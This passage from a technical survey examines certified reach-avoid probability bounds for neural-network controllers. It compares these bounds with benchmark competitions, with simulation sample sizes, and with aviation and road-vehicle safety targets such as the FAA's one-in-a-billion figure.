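Eighty consecutive pendulum runs would have a total failure bound of 0.008 percent, still far below the 6.05 percent for the aircraft encounter. But this holds only if every new run begins in the start set, which the certificate doesn't guarantee.

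A user who needs a deadline can sometimes get one from the certificate. While a run continues, the average of exp V for a logarithmic RASM V shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−ε) per step. It starts at 1 or less. If m is the lowest value of V, exp V is never below e^m, and therefore

P(run still going after n steps) ≤ e^(−m − εn)

Badings and colleagues plot certificates with values between −20 and 75, so m is about −20. If ε were 0.1, the probability that a run was still going would fall below one in a million after 339 steps, or 17 seconds on the pendulum. The probability of success within that time would be at least 99.9998 percent. However, the proof requires only that ε be positive, so the real deadline depends on the certificate and could be much later.

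### Larger systems without probabilities

Programs that don't compute probabilities can handle larger neural-controlled systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition among four such programs on twelve benchmarks. The goal for each benchmark is to prove that every run from the start set meets the requirement, or to find a run that violates it. The table shows the two largest systems and three smaller ones.

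| System | State dimension | Time span | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there | Proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Keep the sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 | Three programs found a violation |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Avoid an unsafe box | Three programs proved it within 8 s each |
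| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Keep all variables between −2 and 2 | Three programs proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance | Unsolved |

Rather than dividing the whole state space into cells, these programs enclose the start set in a shape and move that shape forward in time, enlarging it where necessary so that it still contains every possible run. For the quadrotor, six of the twelve variables start at exactly zero, which keeps the initial shape small. CROWN-Reach still had to divide the start set into 1,024 parts, but a grid over all twelve variables would have 69 billion cells even with only eight per axis.

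The main difficulty is how fast the enclosure grows. A third program, JuliaReach, could prove the quadrotor requirement only for a start set a hundred times narrower than the full one in each of the six variables that vary, or a trillionth of its volume. On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew until it was useless, even though the system has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

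The quadrotor proof covers every start state, but the model has no wind or other random disturbance. Only one of the twelve benchmarks, a simple car model called the unicycle, has an outside disturbance, of at most 0.0001. The method wouldn't work with Gaussian noise, because some run could then reach almost any state, so the enclosure would have to contain the unsafe set.

The competition also includes a version of VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied. The other aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the most dangerous acceleration that the advice permits, the aircraft is safe with an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, but not 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot picks an acceleration in the middle of the permitted range, 22.5 is also safe.

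These results don't include the probability of a violation, whereas Katz and colleagues give an upper limit of 6.05 percent. But the competition is stricter in one respect, because it checks vertical separation every second once 25 seconds remain, rather than only at the end of the countdown.

### Comparisons that the table does not allow

Ranking the pendulum results by probability would be meaningless because the tasks differ. The pendulum starts near upright under bounded noise in the studies by Žikelić and by Badings, but hanging down under Brownian noise in Kong and colleagues' study. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues only require it to stay near upright for one step. In the competition, there is no noise, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, and the angle must be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second into the run.

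Many other differences in the table are also not evidence that one method or controller is better. For instance, the 96.9 percent for cruise control is the best bound from several settings, while the 95 percent for the XV-15 is a preset target.

The success criteria also differ. Žikelić and colleagues reported the best result of a search, while Badings and colleagues required repeated successes for every task except the drone.

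Computing times are only a rough guide. Badings and colleagues used a fast graphics processor and left out the time spent training the initial controller, while Katz and colleagues used nine processor cores. Mazouz and colleagues used a machine with eight cores and state a limit of 1,000 seconds, but their table for jointly found controllers includes successful runs of up to 4,397 seconds.

Comparing results on the same task is safer. For example, the first two pendulum results in the table use the same model and sets.

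### The missing shared benchmark

As of December 2026, there appears to be no shared benchmark for certified probabilities with neural controllers. The ARCH competition has separate categories for neural control and stochastic models. In the stochastic category, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023) described the tools as at an early stage compared with those for non-probabilistic models, and started a collection of minimal problems that all the stochastic tools could run. Two years later, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* added simplified problems for tools that were "previously not directly comparable".

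Some tasks, such as the three two-variable tasks from 2023 and the continuous-time pendulum, have become informal standards within one line of research. But researchers who use cells, polynomials or samples mostly test their methods on other systems, so their bounds are hard to compare with those from neural certificates.

The competition's neural benchmarks could be a starting point, since they come with fixed controllers, start sets and requirements. They would need random disturbances large enough to make the outcome uncertain. On the unicycle benchmark, for instance, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the car reaches its target despite the small disturbance, so random disturbances drawn from the same range would give a reach probability of one.

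## How far the bounds lie from simulated probabilities

A certified bound is a lower limit, so the true probability of success may be far above it. Several studies simulated their systems, which shows roughly how large the gap is. For a few small systems, a short calculation gives the true probability.

### Two measures of the gap

Suppose a controller has a certified lower bound of 0.95 on its success probability and actually succeeds with probability 0.999. These probabilities differ by only 0.049, but the corresponding upper bound on failure probability, 0.05, is 50 times the true value of 0.001. Over 10,000 runs, the bound allows up to 500 failures on average, while the true average is 10.

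The difference between the bound and the true probability can also be large when the ratio of failure probabilities is small. For the cart at mark 2, the certificate V(x) = x gives a bound of 0.333, and the true probability is 0.762. The difference is 0.429, and the ratio is 2.8.

The difference is enough to judge whether a controller usually works, but predicting accidents requires the ratio. The ratio is undefined when the true failure probability is zero, and when a simulation produces no failures, the data give only a lower limit for the ratio.

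### Bounds next to simulations

The table lists the comparisons in the studies covered so far. A dagger (†) marks a published value whose proof has a gap. A dash means the figures cannot be compared or the number of runs is missing.

| System and certificate | Certified | Simulated or computed | Difference | Ratio of failure probabilities | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, cells | 0.975 | 0.9884 | 0.013 | 2.2 | Direct computation |
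| One variable, polynomial | 0.8386 | 0.9884 | 0.150 | 13.9 | Direct computation |
| Two variables, Xue | 0.83 | 0.8445 | 0.015 | 1.1 | 10,000 from each of 10,000 start states |
| Contraction map, RASM | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 16.5 | 1,000 |
| Contraction map, one function with allowances | 0.89† | 0.96 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 1,000 |
| Contraction map, one function per step | 0.95† | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1,000 |
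| Aircraft, one function per step | 0.99† | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.0 | – |
| Two rooms, one function per step | 0.83† | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.1 | – |
| Three rooms, one function per step | 0.79† | 0.82 | 0.03 | 1.2 | – |
| Four jointly trained controllers | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Vehicle, layout v1 | 0.789 on average | 0.94 | – | – | 500 |
| Vehicle, Zigzag layout | 0.710 on average | 1.00 | – | – | 500 |

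The one-variable system is Laurenti and Lahijanian's example from the first section. The contraction map, the aircraft and the rooms come from *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, and none has a neural controller. The contraction map, which shrinks and rotates the state at every step, is the two-variable linear system whose published bound turned out to be doubtful. A polynomial RASM of degree 20 gives a bound of only 0.34 for what appears to be the same start set, and the search fails at degree 24.

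The close match between the bound of 0.95 and the simulated 0.96 is misleading. If the published equations and sets are correct, the upper limit of 0.92 for the start state (1.7, −0.1) rules out the bound, and the simulated 0.96 must come mostly from easier start states. The description of the simulation gives no rule for choosing the start states. A bound just below a simulated average is therefore not necessarily tight.

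Xue's comparison is the most careful, because it uses the lowest frequency over all simulated start states. That minimum is still biased slightly low, because each frequency has a standard error of about 0.0036 and the lowest of 10,000 such estimates is usually below its true value by chance. If all the start states had the same true probability, the minimum would lie about 0.014 below it. The true worst case could therefore be as high as 0.858, which would roughly double the gap to the certified 0.83. Even then, the certified bound on the failure probability would be only 1.2 times the true worst-case value.

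For the four jointly trained controllers, *Training with Hard Constraints* reports a simulated success probability of 1.0 but doesn't state the number of runs or how the start states were chosen. The number of runs matters because fifty successes in fifty runs would be compatible with a true failure probability of 5 percent, in which case the bound could be exact, while a million successes in a million runs would mean that the failure bound is at least 16,000 times too high.

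The certified values for the vehicle are averages over all states, whereas Wicker and colleagues estimated the success frequency from 500 trajectories. The difference between the two would therefore reflect both the looseness of the method and the difficulty of the states the trajectories did not cover.

Other studies report less data for this comparison. For the aircraft encounters, the collision probabilities that Katz and colleagues simulated were slightly below the proved ones. Neustroev and colleagues illustrate their certificates with sample paths instead of a success count, and Cao and colleagues report only whether each search succeeded. The published tables of certified values for the pendulum, the linear system and obstacle avoidance do not include simulated frequencies. A comparison would be most useful for these tasks because they are the main benchmarks for neural controllers.

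### A benchmark that need not fail

For the linear system, though, a reader can check by hand that a constant control always succeeds. From the right-hand start strip, apply u = −0.15. The next state is

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.045x₂ − 0.0675 + 0.01ω₁ and x₂′ = 0.9x₂ − 0.075 + 0.005ω₂

In this strip x₁ is at most 0.25, x₂ is at most 0.1 in absolute value, and so is each ω at most 1. The largest possible x₁′ is therefore

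0.25 + 0.0045 − 0.0675 + 0.01 = 0.197

The smallest value of x₁′ is 0.2 − 0.0045 − 0.0675 − 0.01 = 0.118, and x₂′ lies between −0.17 and 0.02. The target contains every state with both variables between −0.2 and 0.2, so the system reaches it in one step for every allowed disturbance. By symmetry, u = +0.15 does the same from the left-hand strip. Any constant control between −0.21 and −0.144 works from the right-hand strip.

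The best achievable probability is therefore 1, so the certified 93.3 percent reflects the learned controller or the method, not the task.

The method is the more likely cause. The system becomes unsafe only if |x₁| reaches 1.4. Even with full control in the wrong direction and the worst disturbances, x₁ is only about 1.20 after two steps. So a run can fail only if the controller keeps pushing outward for at least three steps, and a disturbance of 0.01 won't make a reasonable controller do that.

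Cao and colleagues provide a cleaner experiment, because their controller is fixed. They tested several types of certificate on a related linear system:

x′ = 0.6x + 0.05y + 0.01θ₁ and y′ = 0.6y + 0.005θ₂

The random numbers θ₁ and θ₂ again lie between −1 and 1. Runs start with |x| between 0.1 and 0.15 and y between −0.1 and 0.1. The target is the square where x and y both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. After one step, |x| is at most 0.105 and |y| is at most 0.065. After two steps, |x| is at most 0.077. Every run therefore reaches the target within two steps, so the true probability is exactly 1.

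Cao and colleagues searched for neural certificates with two hidden layers of either four or eight units each and stopped after ten rounds. Their results for three types of certificate follow.

| Certificate | 60%, four units | 80%, four units | 60%, eight units | 80%, eight units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASM | Found | Failed | Found | Found |
| RASM with a weaker condition | Found | Found | Found | Found |
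| Barrier function plus ranking supermartingale | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The system is the same in every entry. It never fails, but someone who saw only the RASM with four units might conclude that its probability of success is at least 60 percent but below 80. The neural search missed the pair of functions in the last row, but such a pair exists, because a search with polynomials of degree 4 found one for 80 percent in 0.72 seconds.

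### How the inequality loses probability

The RASM proof uses the maximal inequality, which compares the certificate's value at the start with its value at the unsafe level. In the cart example, V(x) = x, so a run from mark 2 starts with V = 2. The cart falls with probability 5/21, and V is then 3, so failures account for 3 × 5/21 = 0.714 of the initial 2. The other 1.286 is the total average decrease in V, at 0.6 per step over an average of 2.14 steps. Ignoring this decrease accounts for the whole gap between 5/21 and the inequality's failure bound of 2/3, which treats the whole 2 as if it could come from failures.

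For any certificate with unsafe level λ, the same accounting gives

V(start) = λ · P(failure) + overshoot + remainder + total average fall

The overshoot is the average amount by which V exceeds λ in failed runs, which here means runs where V reaches λ. The remainder is the average contribution from runs that end in the target with V above zero. The bound is exact only if the last three terms are zero. A RASM must have a positive average fall, so its bound can approach the true probability but not reach it.

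Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* that the inequality does not otherwise make the bounds loose. Their certificates bound the probability of ever reaching a hazard, and must be nonnegative functions that are at least 1 on the hazard and never rise on average elsewhere. Every such function is at least as large as the true probability in every state, and the true probability is itself such a function. The best certificate is therefore exact, and any looseness comes from using a different function.

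Their experiments use small random programs instead of neural controllers, but they isolate this effect well. A solver checks the conditions over all real-valued states, without a grid, so a weak bound can't be due to a safety margin. The programs are also simple enough to work out the true probabilities, shown in the second column of this table. The neural values are averages over the successful attempts out of ten.

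| Program | True failure probability | Linear certificate | Neural certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop on unreliable hardware | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.136 |
| Robot on a road beside a cliff | Below 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.455 | 0.055 |
| Robot on a line, hazard beyond 100 | About 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.099 | 0.027 |

The neural certificates are good in all three rows when judged by the difference in success probability, with errors of 0.018, 0.055 and 0.027. The corresponding ratios are about 1.15, more than 40 million and almost 3 × 10¹⁷.

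In the last program, the robot starts at position 10 and moves two units left or one unit right with equal probability until its position is negative. The hazard starts at 101. The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, satisfies ½φ⁻² + ½φ = 1, so the function φ^(x − 101) is constant on average. It also equals 1 at the hazard, so it is a valid certificate. At the start it gives a bound of φ⁻⁹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹.

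The network that Abate and colleagues found has three hidden units, so its graph consists of a few straight pieces that get steeper to the right. At any bend, the slope can at most double, because otherwise the gain from a step right would exceed the loss from a step left, which is twice as long. Two or three doublings are too few to match a function that grows by 62 percent with every unit of distance. A larger network could come closer. The logarithmic RASM that Badings and colleagues used on the pendulum also helps, because a moderate slope in the logarithm gives exponential growth.

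### What the checks add

Verifying a neural certificate on a grid lowers the certified probability further, because the check by Žikelić and colleagues requires a larger average fall in V than the definition does. Suppose V starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 per step, and a run lasts ten steps on average. V then falls by an average of 0.5 over a run, half its starting value, so the true failure probability is at most half of the failure bound. If no function can satisfy the larger required fall, the search fails and the user has to try a lower probability.

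The verifier also overestimates the average of V at the next step, because it uses the highest possible V on each piece of the disturbance. If V rises in the direction of the noise, a 90 percent bound on the pendulum requires a slope of at least 30 in that direction. With a slope of 30 and a disturbance of up to 0.01 split into six equal pieces, the computed average is 0.05 too high at every step. The learner has to compensate by making V fall more steeply. Using more pieces would reduce the error but take longer to compute.

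In continuous time, Neustroev and colleagues train the network for a higher probability than required because their interval bounds on the generator are loose. They divide the permitted failure probability by a constant κ greater than 1. If κ were 2, a network for a 95 percent requirement would be trained for 97.5 percent. The program accepts a certificate once its computed bound reaches the requirement, so the certificate may prove a higher probability than the published 95 percent.

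Some certificates are loose because their conditions are stricter than the task requires. The third type in the experiment by Cao and colleagues also guarantees a positive probability of staying in the safe set forever. In another of their examples, polynomial searches with this type failed at 15, 50 and 65 percent, while searches with weaker conditions succeeded at all three levels. The RASM requires a fixed minimum fall in V in every relevant state, while the weaker version in the table lets the required fall shrink to zero as V approaches its unsafe level. Every RASM meets this weaker condition, but the reverse isn't true. Using a single certificate for all time steps also lowers the certified probability, as it did on the aircraft model.

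As with the cart, a simulated frequency averaged over start states can be higher than the true probability from the worst start state. This part of the gap doesn't come from looseness in the bound, so a better certificate couldn't remove it.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

Simulations without any failures also give only an upper limit on the failure probability. If the true failure probability is q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q of about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3.0. After n runs without a failure, the failure probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

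| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001%, one in a million | About 3 million |

The vehicle's 500 successful runs in the Zigzag layout thus rule out a failure probability above 0.6 percent for the simulated start states.

Three million simulated runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that a controller's failure rate is at most one in a million. If one run fails, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, where n is the number of runs, so showing the same thing takes 4.74 million runs. A controller with a true failure rate of one in a million would complete three million runs without a failure only 5 percent of the time. One with a tenth of that rate would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within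 10 percent, instead of only bounding it, takes about 380 million runs.

The pendulum model is small, so a computer can quickly simulate three million runs of ten steps each, or 30 million steps in total. Finding the certificate for 99.9999 percent took 137 seconds, so the proof is not necessarily faster than simulation. With a real aircraft, however, three million flights of five seconds each would take 174 days without a break.

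### When a proof is worth more than simulation

A simulation can miss bad start states that a certificate has to cover. If the controller always fails in a corner that makes up 0.01 percent of the start set, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 runs from random start states all miss that corner. The certified bound for the whole start set would still have to be zero.

Showing by simulation that the failure probability is at most one in a million at each of 10,000 start states, with 95 percent confidence that this holds at every one of them, takes about 12 million successful runs from each state, or about 120 billion in total. The states in between remain untested. Each simulation must also stop at some point, whereas a certificate can cover unlimited time.

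A certificate is a poor estimate of how often a system fails. For the nine-room journey, a few hundred simulated runs would be much more informative about usual performance than the 67 percent failure bound. Simulation is also better for comparing two controllers, because a better bound may only reflect a better certificate. It also works with detailed simulators that are too complex for any of the proofs.

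An engineer can use the certificate to decide where to simulate. The RASM bounds the probability of failure from a start state x by V(x)/λ, so its guarantee is weakest for the states with the highest V. If the system almost always succeeds from those states, the certificate is probably loose there. If it often fails, the low bound on success probability reflects a real weakness in the system.

Simulation can also show that a bound is false. For the contraction map, 1,000 runs from the start state (1.7, −0.1) should produce at least 80 failures on average, while the published bound of 0.95 allows only 50. The difference is more than four standard errors, so these runs would almost certainly have revealed this.

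## Distance to aviation and road-vehicle safety targets

Safety engineers usually limit a system's failure rate per hour of operation. A certified bound covers one run, so comparing the two requires assuming a number of runs per hour. The comparison also needs care because none of the official figures is a target for software, including neural networks.

### The aviation figures

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives safety targets for large passenger and cargo airplanes. It describes how manufacturers can comply with the US aviation regulator's rule on system failures, but it is advisory, and manufacturers may propose other methods. The targets apply to failure conditions, which are roughly the effects on the airplane and its occupants when one or more systems fail. More severe effects must be rarer.

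| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

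The phrase "on the order of" makes these limits approximate. For the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the stated limit.

The categories and probabilities match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the limit of one in a billion to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft are probably the closest real counterparts to the drones in the benchmarks.

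The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates the British Civil Aviation Authority made for Concorde in the 1960s. The authority assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these accidents to the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so it later assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allotted 10⁻⁹ per hour to each. The FAA has kept these values because they have resulted in acceptable safety in service, but it does not regard them as accident-rate goals.

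Meeting the numerical target is also not enough. No single failure, however improbable, is allowed to cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is weak evidence of safety if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

The FAA intends these numbers only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the failure of a pump that wears out at a known rate. Software errors are different because a program does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. For complex systems, manufacturers therefore use development assurance, a documented process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe, but it doesn't produce a failure probability.

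### The road-vehicle figures

ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, ranks hazards from A to D. Its suggested limit for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ per hour at levels B and C. As in aviation, software has to meet development requirements but has no assigned failure rate.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where a controller works as designed but can't handle a gust, and it lets manufacturers define and justify their own acceptance criteria. A certified bound measures something closer to these cases, because most of the benchmark models don't include broken components.

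For comparison with human driving, the official estimate for the United States in 2024 is about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, this is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour. This observed rate covers all causes, including drunk driving, so it isn't a design target.

### One run every ten seconds

If a system starts a new run every ten seconds, always from a state in the certified start set, it makes 360 runs per hour. The average number of failures per hour is then at most 360 times the failure bound. A dagger (†) again marks a published value whose proof has a gap.

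| Certified bound | Failures per hour, at most | Multiple of the strictest aviation figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 99.9999% | 0.00036 | 360,000 |
| Four-variable drone, 99.99% | 0.036 | 36 million |
| Pendulum, 92.1% | 28 | 28 billion |
| Eight-variable quadrotor, 95.2%† | 17 | 17 billion |
| Eight-variable quadrotor, 95.2%†, runs back to back | 864 | 864 billion |

The best bound, a failure probability of one in a million per run, therefore allows 3.6 failures per ten thousand hours, or one about every 116 days of continuous operation. This rate is within the aviation limit for minor failure conditions but 36 times the limit for major ones. It is also a thousand times the rate of US road deaths, though a failed pendulum run is far less serious than a death.

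The older pendulum bound of 92.1 percent allows a failure about every two minutes. Over a full hour it guarantees practically nothing.

For the quadrotor, the short horizon matters more than the probability. The bound from Mazouz and colleagues covers 0.2 seconds, so one run every ten seconds leaves 98 percent of each hour uncovered. Covering the whole hour would take 18,000 runs, with up to 864 failures. Extending the horizon to ten seconds at the same probability would cut the number of failures by a factor of 50, about as much as raising the bound from 95.2 to 99.9 percent at the present horizon. To reach one failure in a billion hours with runs of 0.2 seconds, the failure bound per run would have to be 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

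Even the figure of 864 is too favorable, because it assumes back-to-back runs, which are impossible when each run ends in the target and the next has to begin in the start set. It is also too strict, because the failure bound includes every run that is merely late, and a quadrotor that needs 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2 may be perfectly safe.

### Other ways to count

The factor of 360,000 depends heavily on the ten-second assumption. If a failure condition matters only during one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight and converts it by dividing by one hour. A failure bound of one in a million for a landing manoeuvre performed once per flight would then count as 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. This meets the limit for major failure conditions but exceeds the limit for hazardous conditions by a factor of ten and the limit for catastrophic conditions by a factor of a thousand.

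The aviation figures are averages over all flights in the fleet, while a certified bound must hold from the worst start state. If the worst states are rare, the true average failure rate could be much lower than the table suggests, even if the bound is tight.

Aircraft encounters need a different calculation because a collision-avoidance system only matters when another aircraft is already on a dangerous course. For such protective systems, the FAA considers the system's reliability together with the probability of the event it protects against. Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of failure is at most 6.05 percent per encounter. If a near mid-air collision counted as catastrophic, this bound would meet the limit only if these aircraft encounters happened no more than once in 60 million flight hours.

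The FAA might not accept the calculation in any case, because Katz and colleagues' model assigns a probability to pilot errors, which the agency does not currently consider feasible. Instead, specialists check whether pilots can recognise the warning and respond in time without an excessive workload. If they can, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly.

### A certificate value near 27

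At 360 runs per hour, a target of one failure per billion hours requires a failure probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per run. To certify a reach-avoid probability of at least p, a logarithmic certificate has to reach ln(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set. The next table gives this value for each target.

| Target per hour | Failure bound per run | Required certificate value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³, minor | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.8 |
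| 10⁻⁵, major | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.4 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, US road deaths | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 |
| 10⁻⁷, hazardous | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 22.0 |
| 10⁻⁸, ISO 26262 level D | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 24.3 |
| 10⁻⁹, catastrophic | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 26.6 |

The existing bound of 99.9999 percent requires a value of 13.8, and the strictest target requires less than twice that. To meet that target, an ordinary RASM would have to reach 360 billion.

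The certificates that Badings and colleagues plot for the two-variable tasks take values between −20 and 75, so 26.6 looks attainable. Proving the stronger bound would still require the certificate V to be at least 26.6 in every unsafe state, and the value of 75 may occur only in a corner of the state space. The required decrease would also have to hold wherever V is below 26.6, whereas the program needed to check it only where V is below 13.8.

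Someone with the trained networks could test this without new training by computing the certificate's lowest value on the unsafe set and repeating the decrease check up to that level. If the check fails, the learner can start again with the higher target. A certificate that is 1.9 times as steep needs about 3.7 times as many cells with two variables and 14 times as many with four. That seems feasible on the pendulum, which took 137 seconds at 99.9999 percent.

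All of this is extrapolated from two-variable tasks. The planar robot, which has three variables, already failed at 13.8. The drone got to 9.2, but only in half of the attempts.

### What such a small bound depends on

Rounding error is the easiest of the remaining problems. The proof treats the networks as exact functions, but a computer rounds every number. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program that stored the probability 1 − 2.8 × 10⁻¹² in single precision would round it to exactly 1 and then divide by zero when computing λ. Double precision avoids this, and working with logarithms also helps. Near 27, single-precision numbers are 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, and an error of that size in V changes exp V by only 0.0002 percent. Rounding errors add up over the layers of a network, so a rigorous program has to round its bounds outward or leave an explicit margin.

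The assumed disturbance is a bigger problem. The triangular distribution on the pendulum stops at 2.45 standard deviations. If the real disturbance were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, 1.4 percent of draws would fall outside that range. With two draws per step, about a quarter of ten-step runs would include at least one such draw. The proved bound would then no longer apply, although nearly all of these disturbances would be harmless because they are tiny compared with the distance to the unsafe set.

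One remedy is to certify a wider range and count everything beyond it as a failure. With Gaussian noise and a range of 7.5 standard deviations, noise outside that range would add 1.3 × 10⁻¹² to the failure bound of a ten-step run, just under half of the 2.8 × 10⁻¹² allowed. But it is hard to know whether real gusts are still Gaussian at 7.5 standard deviations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the disturbance leaves its range in at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ of all steps would require observing about 11 trillion steps in which it never does, which would take 17,000 years at 0.05 seconds per step.

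Errors in the equations of motion can matter even more. If the model's prediction of the next state is off by δ, the certificate V can be up to L_V · δ higher at the next step than the proof assumes, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. If the slope grew in proportion to the value V reaches, a pendulum certificate that reaches 26.6 would have a Lipschitz constant of about 231, up from 120 at 99.9999 percent.

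Suppose the error has the same size δ at every step and the certificate has no slack in its decrease condition. Over ten steps, the bound on the probability of entering the unsafe set grows by a factor of up to e^(10 · 231 · δ). For δ = 0.001, this is a factor of ten. For δ = 0.01, the size of the largest disturbance to the pendulum's angle, it is a factor of ten billion, which raises the bound from 2.8 × 10⁻¹² to 3 percent. This is a worst case, since real certificates have some slack and real errors don't always push in the most dangerous direction. Still, a steeper certificate gives a better stated probability but tolerates less error in the model.

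The proof itself may also be wrong. If the chance of this is one in a thousand, and the controller then fails in one run in a million, these cases alone add 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability per run, which is 360 times the target. One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess, since several published conditions in this field contain misprints or gaps.

The FAA asks manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should make the analysis or design more conservative, or show that the uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion. For a neural certificate, this would mean proving the bound for a family of models and disturbance distributions. That seems a better use of effort than raising p for a single model from 0.999999 to 0.999999999997.

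### Sharing the target with a backup

Airplane designers rarely need one component to reach 10⁻⁹, because they can build the system so that only two failures together cause a catastrophe. In an FAA example, a hidden failure is present with a probability of at most one in a thousand and the second failure has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, so the combined rate meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

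The same arithmetic applies to a neural controller with a backup. At one run every ten seconds, the best certified controller fails at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The backup may then fail in at most 2.8 out of a million cases when the system needs it. These failures include cases where the monitor doesn't trigger the switch in time, so the monitor must also be extremely reliable.

The calculation also requires the two controllers to fail independently. A gust that makes the neural controller fail may make the backup fail too, and both may rely on the same faulty sensor. If the two fail together in one of every ten thousand failures of the neural controller, the combined rate is at least 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 36 times the limit. Separate certified bounds for each controller don't establish independence. The proof would have to cover both controllers and the switch between them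 in a single model.

### The dispute over the yardstick

One argument for holding neural controllers to the aviation figures is that the underlying rule applies to equipment as installed, with no exception for learned components. Passengers also face the same risk whether a valve or a network causes the crash. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in practice, because doing so with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. A proof is one of the few ways to support a rate that low, so it makes sense to ask how far current proofs are from it.

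The limit applies to a failure condition of the whole airplane, and a component only contributes to it. How much a component may contribute depends on what happens when it fails. Nobody has assigned a severity to a failed pendulum run. If a failed run only meant slightly more work for a pilot, it would be a minor failure condition, and the existing 99.9999 percent would already be enough at one run every ten seconds. If it meant a crash, the rule on single failures would require a backup even at 10⁻⁹.

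Others would say that a certified probability is the wrong kind of test for a neural controller. Regulators do not ask for the failure probability of ordinary flight software, so these critics see little reason to require one for a network. They would instead put the controller through development assurance like any other program.

Development assurance, the usual substitute for a failure probability in software, works because engineers can write down what each part of a program should do and check it. It is weaker for a trained network, whose weights don't correspond to individual requirements. A certified bound provides some of the missing evidence because it covers the network's behaviour from every state in the start set. The probability in the bound comes from disturbances rather than program errors, and aviation already treats some outside conditions statistically. The FAA lists accepted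 probabilities for several of these conditions and allows others that manufacturers can support with valid data.

The second argument therefore seems to hold for the controller's design but not for its behaviour in wind. A safety analysis could use a certified bound as an upper limit on the conditional probability that the controller fails in a run, given the specified gusts. The engineers would then set the required value based on the severity of the failure, the number of runs and the available backups, and it could be far above or below 10⁻⁹.

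Even then, the analysis might not be able to take credit for how rarely the gusts occur. For conditions an airplane is designed to handle, such as flight in cloud, the FAA usually expects the analysis to assume a probability of 1. If regulators treated ordinary gusts the same way, the controller would have to cope with every gust in its design range, and a worst-case proof without probabilities would be more useful than a bound of 99.9999 percent.
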